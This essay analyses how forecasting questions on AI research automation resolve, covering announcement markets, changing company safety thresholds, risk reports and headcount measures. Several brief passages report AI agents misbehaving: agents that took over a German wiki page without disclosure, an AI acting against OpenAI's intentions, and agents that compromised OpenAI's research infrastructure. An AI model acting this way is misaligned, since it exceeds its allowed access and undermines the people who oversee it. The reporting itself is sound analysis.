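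The company's statement must also *confirm* that the conditions were met. A real blog post might describe an agent running a large experiment overnight without mentioning who approved the restart after a crash or what the chips would have cost to rent. Suppose a company has carried out a run that meets every condition, and there is a 50% chance that it publishes anything about the run by the deadline. Suppose also that a published account has a 50% chance of letting a reader work out the cost, and that an account that does so has a 60% chance of also covering the approvals. Under a strict reading, the chance of a YES is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15, so the market would resolve NO 85% of the time even though the event had occurred.

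A more lenient resolver would accept "autonomously" and infer the rest from context. That would make a false NO less likely, but it would allow the vague claims the conditions were supposed to exclude.

### Announcing AGI

Polymarket's question on whether OpenAI will announce artificial general intelligence (AGI) has almost no conditions. It resolves YES if OpenAI or an official representative announces by December 31, 2026 that the company has created AGI, and NO otherwise, according to the rules reproduced in ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026). AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but there is no agreed definition, and the market's rules don't include one.

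Relying on OpenAI's announcement avoids an argument about what AGI is. OpenAI could use any definition it liked, and the market would resolve YES even if traders thought the claim absurd. The market would resolve NO if OpenAI automated all of its research but called the result an automated researcher rather than AGI.

The rules are less clear about what counts as announcing. The main source is official information from OpenAI, but "a consensus of credible reporting" also counts. ClearMarket, which grades how clearly prediction markets specify their outcomes, gives this one a C, partly because the rules don't cover conflicts between these sources. For example, an executive might say in an interview that OpenAI has "basically" built AGI, newspapers might report that as an announcement, and OpenAI's press office might deny it the next day. Only approved proposers can suggest an outcome for this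 market, and a dispute would go to the UMA token holders.

The problem is worse when a question also counts hints. Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI* allowed hints as well as claims, with a deadline at the end of 2025. One trader thought OpenAI's behaviour already amounted to hinting. Another pointed to an article suggesting that executives might hint at AGI to get out of a contract, and argued that this should not count. A third complained that the hint clause allowed a YES even if the consensus was that OpenAI had no AGI.

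On June 3, 2026, Polymarket's price was 12%, with about $78,000 traded since the market opened. Converting that price into a probability that OpenAI will *have* AGI by the deadline again requires two assumptions about how the company behaves. If OpenAI had a 60% chance of announcing AGI it had built and a 10% chance of announcing AGI it had not built, the price would imply a probability of (0.12 − 0.10) ÷ (0.60 − 0.10), or 4%. If those chances were 30% and 2%, because the company was more secretive and more scrupulous, the same price would imply 36%.

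The title of a question often leaves out that it is settled by a company's announcement. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* is resolved by whether OpenAI *announces* that it has done so, with the outcome "verified from OpenAI". In April 2026, its prices were 15% for before 2027, 26% for before 2028 and 44% for before 2030. Someone who reads only the title would mistake the 44% for the chance that OpenAI achieves AGI before 2030.

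An empty claim could trigger Polymarket's market much more easily than Hillebrandt's, but a real achievement is also much more likely to fail to trigger Hillebrandt's. Neither market can resolve on an achievement that a company doesn't announce. A trader on the Manifold market about hints said that if OpenAI reached AGI internally and kept quiet, there would be no way to make a market on it.

### Reasons to announce early

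Money is the most obvious reason to announce early. OpenAI set its intern goal on the day it completed its conversion into a public benefit corporation (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*). It announced the goal alongside plans to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*). A company planning to spend that much needs investors to believe that its research is on schedule, and missing a public deadline would be awkward. OpenAI also has products to sell, and Altman repeated the September claim to 2,500 developers in the keynote where he launched a cheaper model and a $500 subscription.

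Recruitment gives a weaker reason, and such statements can discourage recruits as well as attract them. Brown made his remark at a conference where young researchers were lining up at OpenAI's booth to meet its recruiters. The remark might appeal to people who want to work with the most advanced research tools, but it also implied that a model might get the work instead of those hoping for an internship.

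A question writer can limit early claims by fixing the definition when the question opens, so the company cannot supply its own later. For the research intern, the criteria could have required OpenAI to report that its system completed at least half of a stated set of day-long tasks without help. Patwardhan's figure of "more than a third" would not have met that condition. The writer could also require the company to publish the tasks or let an outside evaluator confirm the result.

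Hillebrandt's list of official sources excludes interviews and social media posts, where people speak imprecisely, but includes the company newsroom, where a marketing claim would normally appear.

### Reasons to announce late or never

Regulation can discourage a company from disclosing what its AI has done. According to the forecast attached to Hillebrandt's market, one reason to expect a NO is that laboratories may not want to provoke regulators or look reckless by admitting that an AI spent millions of dollars unsupervised. Competition can also discourage disclosure, because details of how an agent runs experiments could help a rival build one. OpenAI promised in September to keep reporting its progress, but said it would balance this against protecting security and proprietary information.

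Embarrassing news can also affect when a company makes an announcement. Kahn reported that, days before the September post, evidence emerged that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* noted that the intern announcement came a day after OpenAI acknowledged an incident of misalignment, in which its AI acted against the company's intentions. OpenAI could choose when to announce the intern, but it had less control over the timing of the bad news, which had already started to come out.

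A company that wants regulation, or wants to influence it, has a reason to publish evidence that its research is speeding up, so fear of regulation may not always keep companies quiet. OpenAI argued in its September post that it and other companies should have to track publicly how far AI is improving itself. On the same day, Pachocki called for mandatory safety rules and said he hoped for voluntary slowdowns.

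A question can reduce the effect of a company's silence by accepting other evidence, such as a named executive's testimony, a court filing or a leaked document that the company confirms. It can also resolve some months after the deadline and count later statements that the company reached the milestone in time. Waiting helps only if the criteria depend on when the company *reached* the milestone. If they depend on when the company *announced* it, a statement in March about a system that existed in December would miss a year-end deadline. Polymarket's clause on credible reporting does not solve the problem of silence, because newspaper reports that OpenAI privately believed it had AGI would not be an announcement by OpenAI.

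Some employees know what their company is about to announce. Drew reported in *When Will We Reach AGI* that companies are scrambling to stop staff from using confidential information to bet on prediction markets, and that bets on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million in one week. Insider trading could make the price of an announcement question more accurate in the final days about when a press release will come out, but an insider might know the timing without having any view on whether the claim in the release is true.

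If a law required the regular reports that OpenAI proposes, companies would have much less control over timing. A resolver could read the report on its due date, and anyone could see if it was missing. Companies could still choose favourable definitions unless the law also specified what they had to measure.

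## Questions tied to thresholds in company safety policies

Several AI companies publish safety policies that describe levels of AI capability at which they plan to strengthen their safeguards. A question writer can pick one of these levels and ask when the company will first report that a model has reached it. Because the threshold is public beforehand, such a question avoids one weakness of OpenAI's research intern goal, which OpenAI did not formally define until the day it declared success. The companies also regularly publish their own views of whether their models have reached these thresholds.

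The company that sets a threshold also runs the tests and writes the report, and it can change the threshold's definition while a forecasting question is open. Anthropic changed its definition twice in 2026 before announcing in November that it had met the latest version.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

In July 2025, the Risk Threshold Forecasting community on Metaculus opened several questions about thresholds in company safety policies. One of them, Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025), covers the High and Critical levels of what OpenAI calls "AI Self-improvement". On November 17, 2025, the median forecasts from 45 people were December 16, 2028 for High and September 2031 for Critical.

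The Manifold question *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level*, which a user called Bayesian copied from Metaculus, reproduces the definitions in the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would, compared with how they worked in 2024.

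No test score can settle whether a model has reached OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI would have to estimate how much a good mid-career engineer would have helped each of its researchers as an assistant in 2024, and then judge whether the model helps them as much now. The research intern that OpenAI announced in September 2026 doesn't settle the question either. An intern is junior to a mid-career engineer, but a researcher with a hundred tireless interns might get more done than one with a single experienced assistant.

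A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold in two ways. One is to be "a superhuman research scientist agent", which OpenAI calls a leading indicator. The other, which it calls a lagging indicator, is to bring about an improvement as large as the step from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks in 2024. That pace would have to last for several months, so even a prompt report would come months after the acceleration began.

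In December 2025, Bayesian's market gave a 46% chance to "Before H1 2028" and 59% to "Before H2 2028", which roughly agrees with the Metaculus median. But the labels are ambiguous. "Before H1 2026" stood at 16%, although it literally meant before New Year's Day, only weeks away. Traders may have read it as "by the end of the first half of 2026", or nobody may have bothered to correct the price, since traders had exchanged only about 870 units of play money.

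OpenAI had already replaced this part of its framework once, in April 2025. The earlier version had a category called Model Autonomy, and models such as o3-mini had reached its Medium level. After the change, any open question about when a model would reach the next level of Model Autonomy would have referred to a category OpenAI no longer used.

### Anthropic's levels 4 and 5

The same community asked about Anthropic in Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025). The median forecasts in 2025 were August 14, 2027 for level 4 and February 22, 2028 for level 5. Only two people had contributed, so the dates don't show much consensus.

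Both levels come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version in force when the question opened. Level 4 was the ability to "fully automate" the job of a junior, remote-only Anthropic researcher. Level 5 was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", and Anthropic supplied a calculation for it.

Effective scaling combines growth in the computing power used for training with improvements in method that achieve the same result with less computing power. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024, computing power grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms were equivalent to another 2.8-fold, and improvements made after the main training run to another 3-fold. Multiplied together, these come to about 35-fold a year, or 35 × 35 over two years, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. A model would reach level 5 if Anthropic "observed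 or projected" 1,000-fold growth in a single year.

Anthropic could reach level 5 before level 4 if AI tools doubled the pace of research by making every researcher faster but still failed at some part of a junior researcher's job. Both forecasters' medians, however, followed the numbering, with level 4 first.

Google DeepMind's safety framework also has levels for machine learning R&D, one for substantially accelerating AI progress and another for fully automating a research team's work. In 2026 the company reported that its models had not reached either level. The Manifold market on Google's first "autonomy level" resolves according to Google's reports, so there was no basis for resolving it.

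### Raising safeguards without reporting a threshold

A company may strengthen its safeguards without deciding whether a model has reached the threshold. Under version 2.2 of its safety policy, Anthropic would treat a model as having passed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. In May 2025, Anthropic activated a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

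At least two Manifold markets depended on how to interpret Anthropic's statements about ASL-3. One of them, *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3*, would resolve YES only if Anthropic said so clearly and "without hedging" by the end of 2025. Its creator first planned to resolve it YES, but decided to wait for a final determination after a commenter pointed out that Anthropic had not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold.

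The market's description added to the confusion by quoting Anthropic's 2023 policy, which used "ASL-3" as a label for AI systems. Since October 2024, Anthropic had used the term only for groups of safeguards, so a model could run under ASL-3 protections without being called ASL-3 itself. A resolver who read the description literally might have waited for a statement that Anthropic no longer had any reason to make.

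The other market, Manifold's *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3*, was about whether the first such system would qualify because of misuse or because of its autonomy. Its creator called the May announcement "dicey" but thought it did not resolve the market yet. Earlier that month, after another policy change, he had decided to count the new weapons threshold as misuse and the new thresholds for AI R&D and for two-to-eight-hour programming tasks as autonomy. The market would also resolve N/A, after six months, if Anthropic adopted a policy that prevented it from disclosing the answer.

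These markets show why a question should specify whether precautionary safeguards count. If they do, the question resolves YES even when Anthropic merely cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold. If they don't, the question may stay open for a long time, because a company that has already adopted the safeguards has little reason to finish investigating whether the model reached it.

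### How Anthropic rewrote its threshold

Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI R&D in October 2024 and split it into levels 4 and 5 in March 2025. It replaced both levels in February 2026 and had rewritten the replacement by July, the third redefinition in 21 months. When the Metaculus question opened, its two forecasters' median date for level 4 was about 25 months away, so they were predicting a report under a definition that was unlikely to still be in use by then.

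Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the two levels with a single threshold, which would be reached when Anthropic determined that a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research group GovAI, that Anthropic had previously defined level 5 this way. The new policy has no threshold corresponding to level 4.

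Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, changed the threshold again. One of the two ways Anthropic can now reach it is to have models that could "fully substitute" for its entire set of research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. This is much harder to meet than the old level 4, which concerned one junior employee.

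The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic must "observe or expect" a pace at least double what it would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. It measures that sustained pace over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

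| | May 2025, level 5 | February 2026 | July 2026, acceleration route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | An ability to accelerate progress | A model | The overall pace of progress |
| Pace required | Two years' progress in one | Two years' progress in one | Two years' progress in one |
| Compared with | 2018–2024 average | 2018–2024 | The faster of the expected and the best observed pace without AI help |
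| Can a forecast suffice? | Yes, if "projected" | Unclear | Yes, if Anthropic "expects" it |
| Role of automation | The AI must be able to cause the speed-up | The model must be able to produce it | Plausibly a substantial cause |

A footnote to version 3.4 explains what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year the computing power used for training grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for an effective scaleup of 3 × 3 = 9. A year at double the pace contains two normal years of progress, so the scaleup is 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling the scaleup to 18 would mean a company was moving only about 1.3 times as fast as normal, since 9 raised to the power 1.3 is roughly 18.

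In this example, the threshold is also hard to reach through better research alone. AI can speed up work on algorithms fairly quickly, but new data centres take longer. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year to bring the total to 81, and that much algorithmic progress normally takes three years. Anthropic warns in the same footnote that doubling researchers' productivity, which is an input to research, does not necessarily double the pace of research.

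The consequences of declaring that the threshold had been reached also changed. Under the 2025 policy, level 5 required at least enough security to keep state-level attackers from stealing a model, and level 4 required Anthropic to write a detailed argument that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic believed such demanding requirements gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold. Since February 2026, Anthropic has recommended the stronger security standard for the whole industry but does not promise to meet that standard alone.

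The revision changed what Anthropic had to achieve, and it probably made Anthropic more willing to report achieving it. A forecaster in 2025 might have given a 50% chance that Anthropic would admit to reaching level 5 within a few months of doing so. The same forecaster could reasonably have raised that figure after February 2026 without learning anything new about AI.

Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4*, another copy of a Metaculus question, resolves "As reported by Anthropic". In December 2025 traders gave 50% to "Before H1 2028" and 48% to "Before H2 2028". These odds are inconsistent, because anything that happens before the earlier date also happens before the later one. Two months later Anthropic stopped specifying escalating safety levels and removed its references to the ASL-4 standards from the policy. Without a rule for finding an equivalent, the market's resolution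 depends on Anthropic using a label that it has dropped.

### From the August risk report to the November filing

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, which could be used to resolve questions, but the evidence behind such a report can be thin. By the first one, in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they were no longer informative. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore based its finding mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

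METR agreed in its review that the risk of catastrophe from this model automating research was very low, but not because of Anthropic's evidence. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the report overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. If METR had relied on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. A resolver who copied Anthropic's answer would have reached the right outcome, but on evidence that METR found inadequate.

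Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the revised threshold and gave more information than the law required. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was glad that the 186 pages included so much that Anthropic could have withheld. Anthropic reported that progress in AI R&D had sped up but that its pace had not yet doubled. SiliconANGLE noted that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

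Anthropic was less certain still in the private report that METR saw. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below a factor of 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

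In the footnote's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean an annual scaleup of about 76 instead of 81. Nobody can measure the pace of AI research accurately enough to distinguish the two, but a question that resolves on Anthropic's report must resolve NO at 1.97 and YES at 2.00.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, assessed the models Anthropic had nearly four months earlier, on July 15. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review accompanied a broader assessment of Anthropic's research, from which the company had redacted much of the evidence.

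"Plausible" is a weaker finding than it may sound. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July 15. A question about what Anthropic reported in August resolves NO easily, but whether the company had in fact reached the threshold by then would have no clear answer, even for people who had seen the private data.

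Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and US law required it to describe the risks to investors in a prospectus. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph:

- On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On November 2, it added that this had already occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
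- On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models.

The last version is in Anthropic's *S-1/A-2*, the second amendment to the prospectus. Anthropic dropped an earlier sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The omission probably doesn't mean that one now did, because in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day before the amendment, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic also wrote that the model did not seem close to replacing all of its research staff, so the November determination must rest on the acceleration route.

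The two documents are compatible. A company can expect its research to reach double speed soon without attributing that to the model it has just released. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's expectation, because the company did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Some announcement questions accept only those sources, and anyone resolving such a question would have had to ignore the most important statement Anthropic had made on the subject.

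### How the 2025 question should resolve

On a literal reading, the Metaculus question remains open for both levels. It depends on Anthropic reporting that "an AI system" has reached a level, and Anthropic identified no such system in November. It had also removed levels 4 and 5 from its policy more than eight months earlier. If Metaculus always kept to this reading, the question could hardly resolve to any date, because Anthropic has no reason to report on levels it has abolished. Even if AI were doing the work of every researcher at the company by 2030, the question would still show in 2041 that Anthropic had never reported level 4.

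The question was evidently meant to find out when Anthropic would acknowledge that AI had automated or accelerated its research to a dangerous degree. On that reading, there is a good case that level 5 resolved on November 10, 2026, about fifteen months before the median forecast. The current threshold developed from level 5 through version 3.0. Counting expected acceleration is not new either, since Anthropic would also have counted "projected" growth in 2025.

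The new threshold is also probably harder to reach than the old one. If the fastest sustained pace without AI help was 50-fold a year, doubling it would require 2,500-fold growth in a year, well above the 1,000-fold needed for level 5. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic now defines the threshold by aggregate capabilities rather than effective training compute. But it would be strange to reject a report made under the stricter definition just because the threshold had a different name.

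The old definition had its own flaw, because Anthropic's policy rounded 35 × 35, which is 1,225, to 1,000. If METR's factor of 1.97 applied to the 2018–2024 average, a year's growth would be about 1,100-fold, which is above the rounded figure but below the exact one. METR's figure compares progress with a different baseline, so this doesn't show that Anthropic reached level 5 in July, but it does show that the rounding could have decided the question.

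The lack of a named system is a better argument for waiting. FutureSearch's AI forecaster made the same point about a similar FutureSearch question, *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination*, which requires either a statement that a model has crossed a threshold or the activation of equivalent safeguards. The forecaster judged that the November filing did not qualify, because Anthropic's determination was about the company as a whole. It still gave a 78% chance of a qualifying event before May 21, 2027, mostly because it thought Anthropic would probably activate new safeguards by then.

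That forecast depends on how Anthropic describes what it does. Anthropic plans to have comprehensive monitoring of its internal AI development by January 1, 2027. As FutureSearch notes, a newly listed company may be cautious about formal declarations and could present the same measures as routine policy updates. The question can still be resolved after the abolition of ASL-4 because its wording includes "equivalent", but somebody will have to decide what is equivalent to a standard that Anthropic never fully defined.

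The distinction between a model and the company also matters in Anthropic's own policy. Anthropic promises an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, which is one that Anthropic has concluded crosses the threshold for automated AI R&D. In November it concluded that the company as a whole had met the threshold, but it didn't name a model that had crossed it. Whether the promise now applies is therefore as debatable as how the Metaculus question should resolve.

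Level 4 is a clearer case. Anthropic's November statement is not relevant to it, because a doubled pace of progress does not imply that AI can do a junior researcher's entire job. Anthropic also doesn't have to tell anyone if AI reaches that point. Metaculus could appoint somebody to judge whether AI has reached it, but the question was about what Anthropic would report. Annulling level 4 would fit Metaculus's rules, since the wording no longer matches anything Anthropic reports on.

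As of early December 2026, Metaculus does not appear to have resolved either level or published a ruling. The question is open until January 1, 2041, so Metaculus does not have to decide soon. Waiting is the better choice for level 5 because Anthropic has promised further reports on the threshold, and its next risk report is due by about February 2027. If Anthropic names a system in that report and confirms that it had already made that determination in November, Metaculus could still record November 10 as the date.

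## Questions settled by hiring, headcount and workplace data

If AI could do a researcher's job, a company would have less reason to pay people to do it, and its payroll and job adverts should eventually reflect that. A question writer can therefore ask whether a laboratory will employ fewer researchers by a certain date, or stop hiring junior ones. To meet these criteria, the company has to cut staff or stop hiring, not just make a claim about AI, and that is an expensive mistake if AI can't do the work.

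The number of researchers a laboratory employs depends on its budget and how much research it wants done, as well as on how much of the work is automated. Data on how staff spend their working day measure automation more directly, but laboratories usually don't publish them.

### Five measures of automation at work

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose fourteen measures, five of which concern a laboratory's staff, time and spending.

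Researcher headcount covers the number and seniority of AI researchers on each team. It excludes people who build products on top of existing AI systems, as well as business, marketing and legal staff. A fall in headcount would suggest that, with AI's help, the necessary research takes fewer people.

Software would measure *time allocation* by classifying what is on researchers' screens as, for example, debugging code, designing experiments or reviewing an AI's output. If researchers moved from doing the work themselves to instructing and checking AI, that would be strong evidence of automation.

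The *distribution of computing power* is how a laboratory divides its chips among training, experiments, serving customers and running AI for its own staff. As agents take over research, the share used to run AI for staff should grow. Comparing this share with the share used to serve customers helps distinguish automation from ordinary company growth.

The *capital share* is the percentage of research spending that goes on computing:

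capital share = computing costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

A laboratory that spends $800 million on computing and $200 million on staff and everything else has a capital share of 80%. Replacing staff with agents would raise the share, but so would a larger training run. If the laboratory spent another $800 million on computing, the share would rise to 89% with the same people doing the same jobs.

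*Staff surveys* ask researchers how much AI speeds up each of their tasks, or how far it could replace a newly hired junior colleague.

| Measure | Can outsiders estimate it? | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Roughly, from public profiles | Funding, strategy, the labour market |
| Time allocation | No | Thinking done away from the screen, changes in company priorities |
| Distribution of computing power | Roughly, from spending | More efficient methods, demand from customers |
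| Capital share | Only if the company publishes detailed accounts | Bigger training runs, chip prices, waste |
| Staff surveys | Only if the company publishes them | Misjudged gains, tasks people no longer think of as theirs |

Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders start with headcount and the distribution of computing power. But estimates of computing power based on spending don't show in detail how the chips are used, and the distribution can change for reasons unrelated to automation. In July 2026, after OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service used for training. The computing power going to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, fell sharply. A question about the share of chips used for training could have resolved because of a security incident.

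Surveys are easy to run, but their answers are hard to interpret. In March 2026, the median answer from Anthropic's staff was that AI had raised their output fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that this figure is ambiguous. Taken literally, it would mean that AI is worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they work now. But an employee might give the same answer because the coding part of their job goes four times as fast.

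People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, describes an experiment there in which open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%. Part of the reason was that they had little experience with the tools, whereas Anthropic's staff have plenty.

Even with perfect data, the question writer would have to decide what number counts as replacing researchers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) criticises the proposed measures because they lag behind events and have no threshold for action. It also cites a more direct figure from Anthropic, which reported that as of August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of its R&D work. "Leads" is the level just below full automation on Epoch AI's scale.

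A question could ask when that figure will reach 50%. But Anthropic would be rating its own work, and a laboratory where AI led half the work would still need people to supervise it.

### What outsiders can count

A company listed on a US stock exchange normally gives its total number of employees and its research and development spending in its annual report. Neither figure separates AI researchers from other staff. Alphabet, for example, reports headcount for the whole company but not for Google DeepMind separately. Private companies generally don't have to publish either number.

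Job adverts are more up to date than annual reports, but they show planned rather than actual hiring. One advert can cover several positions or stay online after the company has filled the job. Laboratories also recruit well-known researchers by approaching them directly, so a fall in advertised jobs need not mean a fall in hiring.

Outsiders can use LinkedIn and similar professional networks to count the people who say they work at a laboratory, but some employees never create a profile and others take months to record a new job. Job titles are not much help in telling researchers from engineers, because OpenAI and Anthropic call many of both "member of technical staff".

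Job titles can also change while a question is open. Munis (2026) reported in February that the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, thought the title "software engineer" could disappear by the end of the year. If a laboratory renamed all its software engineers "builders", a question that counted software engineers would resolve as if they had left.

A company may not define "researcher" the way the question does. OpenAI uses the word for any member of its research organisation, including some people who manage projects or build infrastructure. A resolver who compared an earlier OpenAI figure with an outsider's later count of research scientists could wrongly conclude that the number of researchers had fallen sharply.

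### Why headcount misleads in both directions

The number of researchers a laboratory needs is roughly

researchers = research the laboratory wants and can pay for ÷ research per person

AI raises research per person. Headcount falls only if that rises faster than the amount of research the laboratory wants and can afford.

A question on whether a laboratory's research staff will shrink can resolve NO even if AI doubles what each researcher gets done. Suppose this happens at a laboratory with 500 researchers. It could do the same amount of research with 250 people, but in the same year it raises a great deal of money and grows to 800. Without AI, it would need 1,600 researchers to do as much, 800 more than it has.

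The laboratory may even have hired more people because of AI. If each researcher produces twice as much, and there is plenty left to discover, each new hire is worth more to the company. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable until automation is complete, so headcount could stay high or rise as long as some essential step, such as setting the direction of research, still needs people. The answer to a question about headcount might therefore show no sign of automation for years, then change suddenly when AI takes over the last step.

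Now suppose that AI has made no difference at another laboratory with 500 researchers. An investor pulls out, and the laboratory cuts its research staff to 350. It does 30% less research, but a question on whether its headcount will fall by a quarter resolves YES. Its executives might also attribute the cuts to AI, which would reassure customers and investors more than admitting that the money had run out.

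Research output would distinguish the two laboratories, since it more than tripled at one and fell at the other. But outsiders can't measure it any better than they can measure automation.

A very large fall in headcount would be more convincing. If a laboratory cut its research staff by 90% and went on releasing better models at the same rate, few people would doubt that AI was doing the work. A question with that threshold would rarely produce a false YES, but it could easily resolve NO even after AI had taken over the research, if only because laying people off is slow and expensive.

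Hiring should change sooner than headcount, because a company can stop recruiting without dismissing anyone. When Noam Brown said he preferred GPT-5.6 to a human intern for most tasks, The Information added that human internships were likely to be scarce at OpenAI. Neither statement establishes that the model can replace an intern. Brown was giving one person's preference, and "most tasks" leaves some for which he would want a human. Companies also use internships to find future employees, so OpenAI could keep hiring interns even if a model did their tasks better. It could also cut internships because its researchers had no time to supervise them.

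### Agent-workdays and inference bills at OpenAI

OpenAI's September announcement of its research intern came with unusually detailed figures on how its researchers use AI. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, total agent runtime had been lower than total human labour.

An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent's running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that a ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to one human workday means agents run for a combined 24.8 hours for every eight-hour day a person works. The total includes agents running at the same time and subagents that other agents start.

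A question on whether AI will do most of the research labour at OpenAI could resolve YES on these figures, since agents account for 3.1 of every 4.1 workdays, or 76%. But running time is a poor measure of work. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach counts as much as one that finds a useful result in the same time. If OpenAI released a model that did the same tasks in half the time, the ratio of agent to human workdays would fall from 3.1 to about 1.6, even though the AI had improved.

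OpenAI also reported what the agents would cost at the prices it charges customers. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A price cut would lower these figures without any change in how people worked, and wasteful use would raise them.

The type of work the agents do is more informative. OpenAI sorted their output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks and found increases in every category between January and August, though high-level planning was still a minimal part of the total. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI warned that its computing power had also grown, so AI may not account for all of the increase.

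A less prominent finding comes closer to showing AI replacing human work. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in a main technical support channel also declined, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where the questions had moved. AI seems to have taken over this support, though it is a small part of what a researcher does.

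### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Code is attractive to question writers because it is easy to count, but writing it is only one part of research.

Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, and that every project needs the two in fixed proportions. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, a project that took one day now takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8 = 0.56 days, so she completes about 1.8 times as many projects. Even if coding took no time, the other work would still take half a day per project, so faster coding alone can at most double her output.

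Kwa includes this strict bottleneck as a limiting case and argues that it does not apply to Anthropic. Under fixed proportions, each project needs only so much code, so the amount of code could not have more than doubled either. It rose eightfold, so researchers must be getting something out of the extra code, unless much of it is padding or they are wasting their time.

His simplest alternative is a standard economic model, the Cobb-Douglas production function, in which more code always helps but by less and less. If coding took a share β of a researcher's time before AI, and code output has grown by a factor M, research output grows by

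U = M^β

With β at one half and M at 8, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa then varied how easily extra code can substitute for other research work. The estimate hardly changed, although the picture of a researcher's day changed completely:

| How easily code substitutes for other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Growth in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
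| Poorly | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| Moderately | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| Well | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

These results show that time allocation can be a poor measure of how much AI has raised output. A question on whether Anthropic's researchers will spend less than a quarter of their time coding would resolve YES in the first row and NO in the last, even though AI has raised their output by nearly the same amount in both cases.

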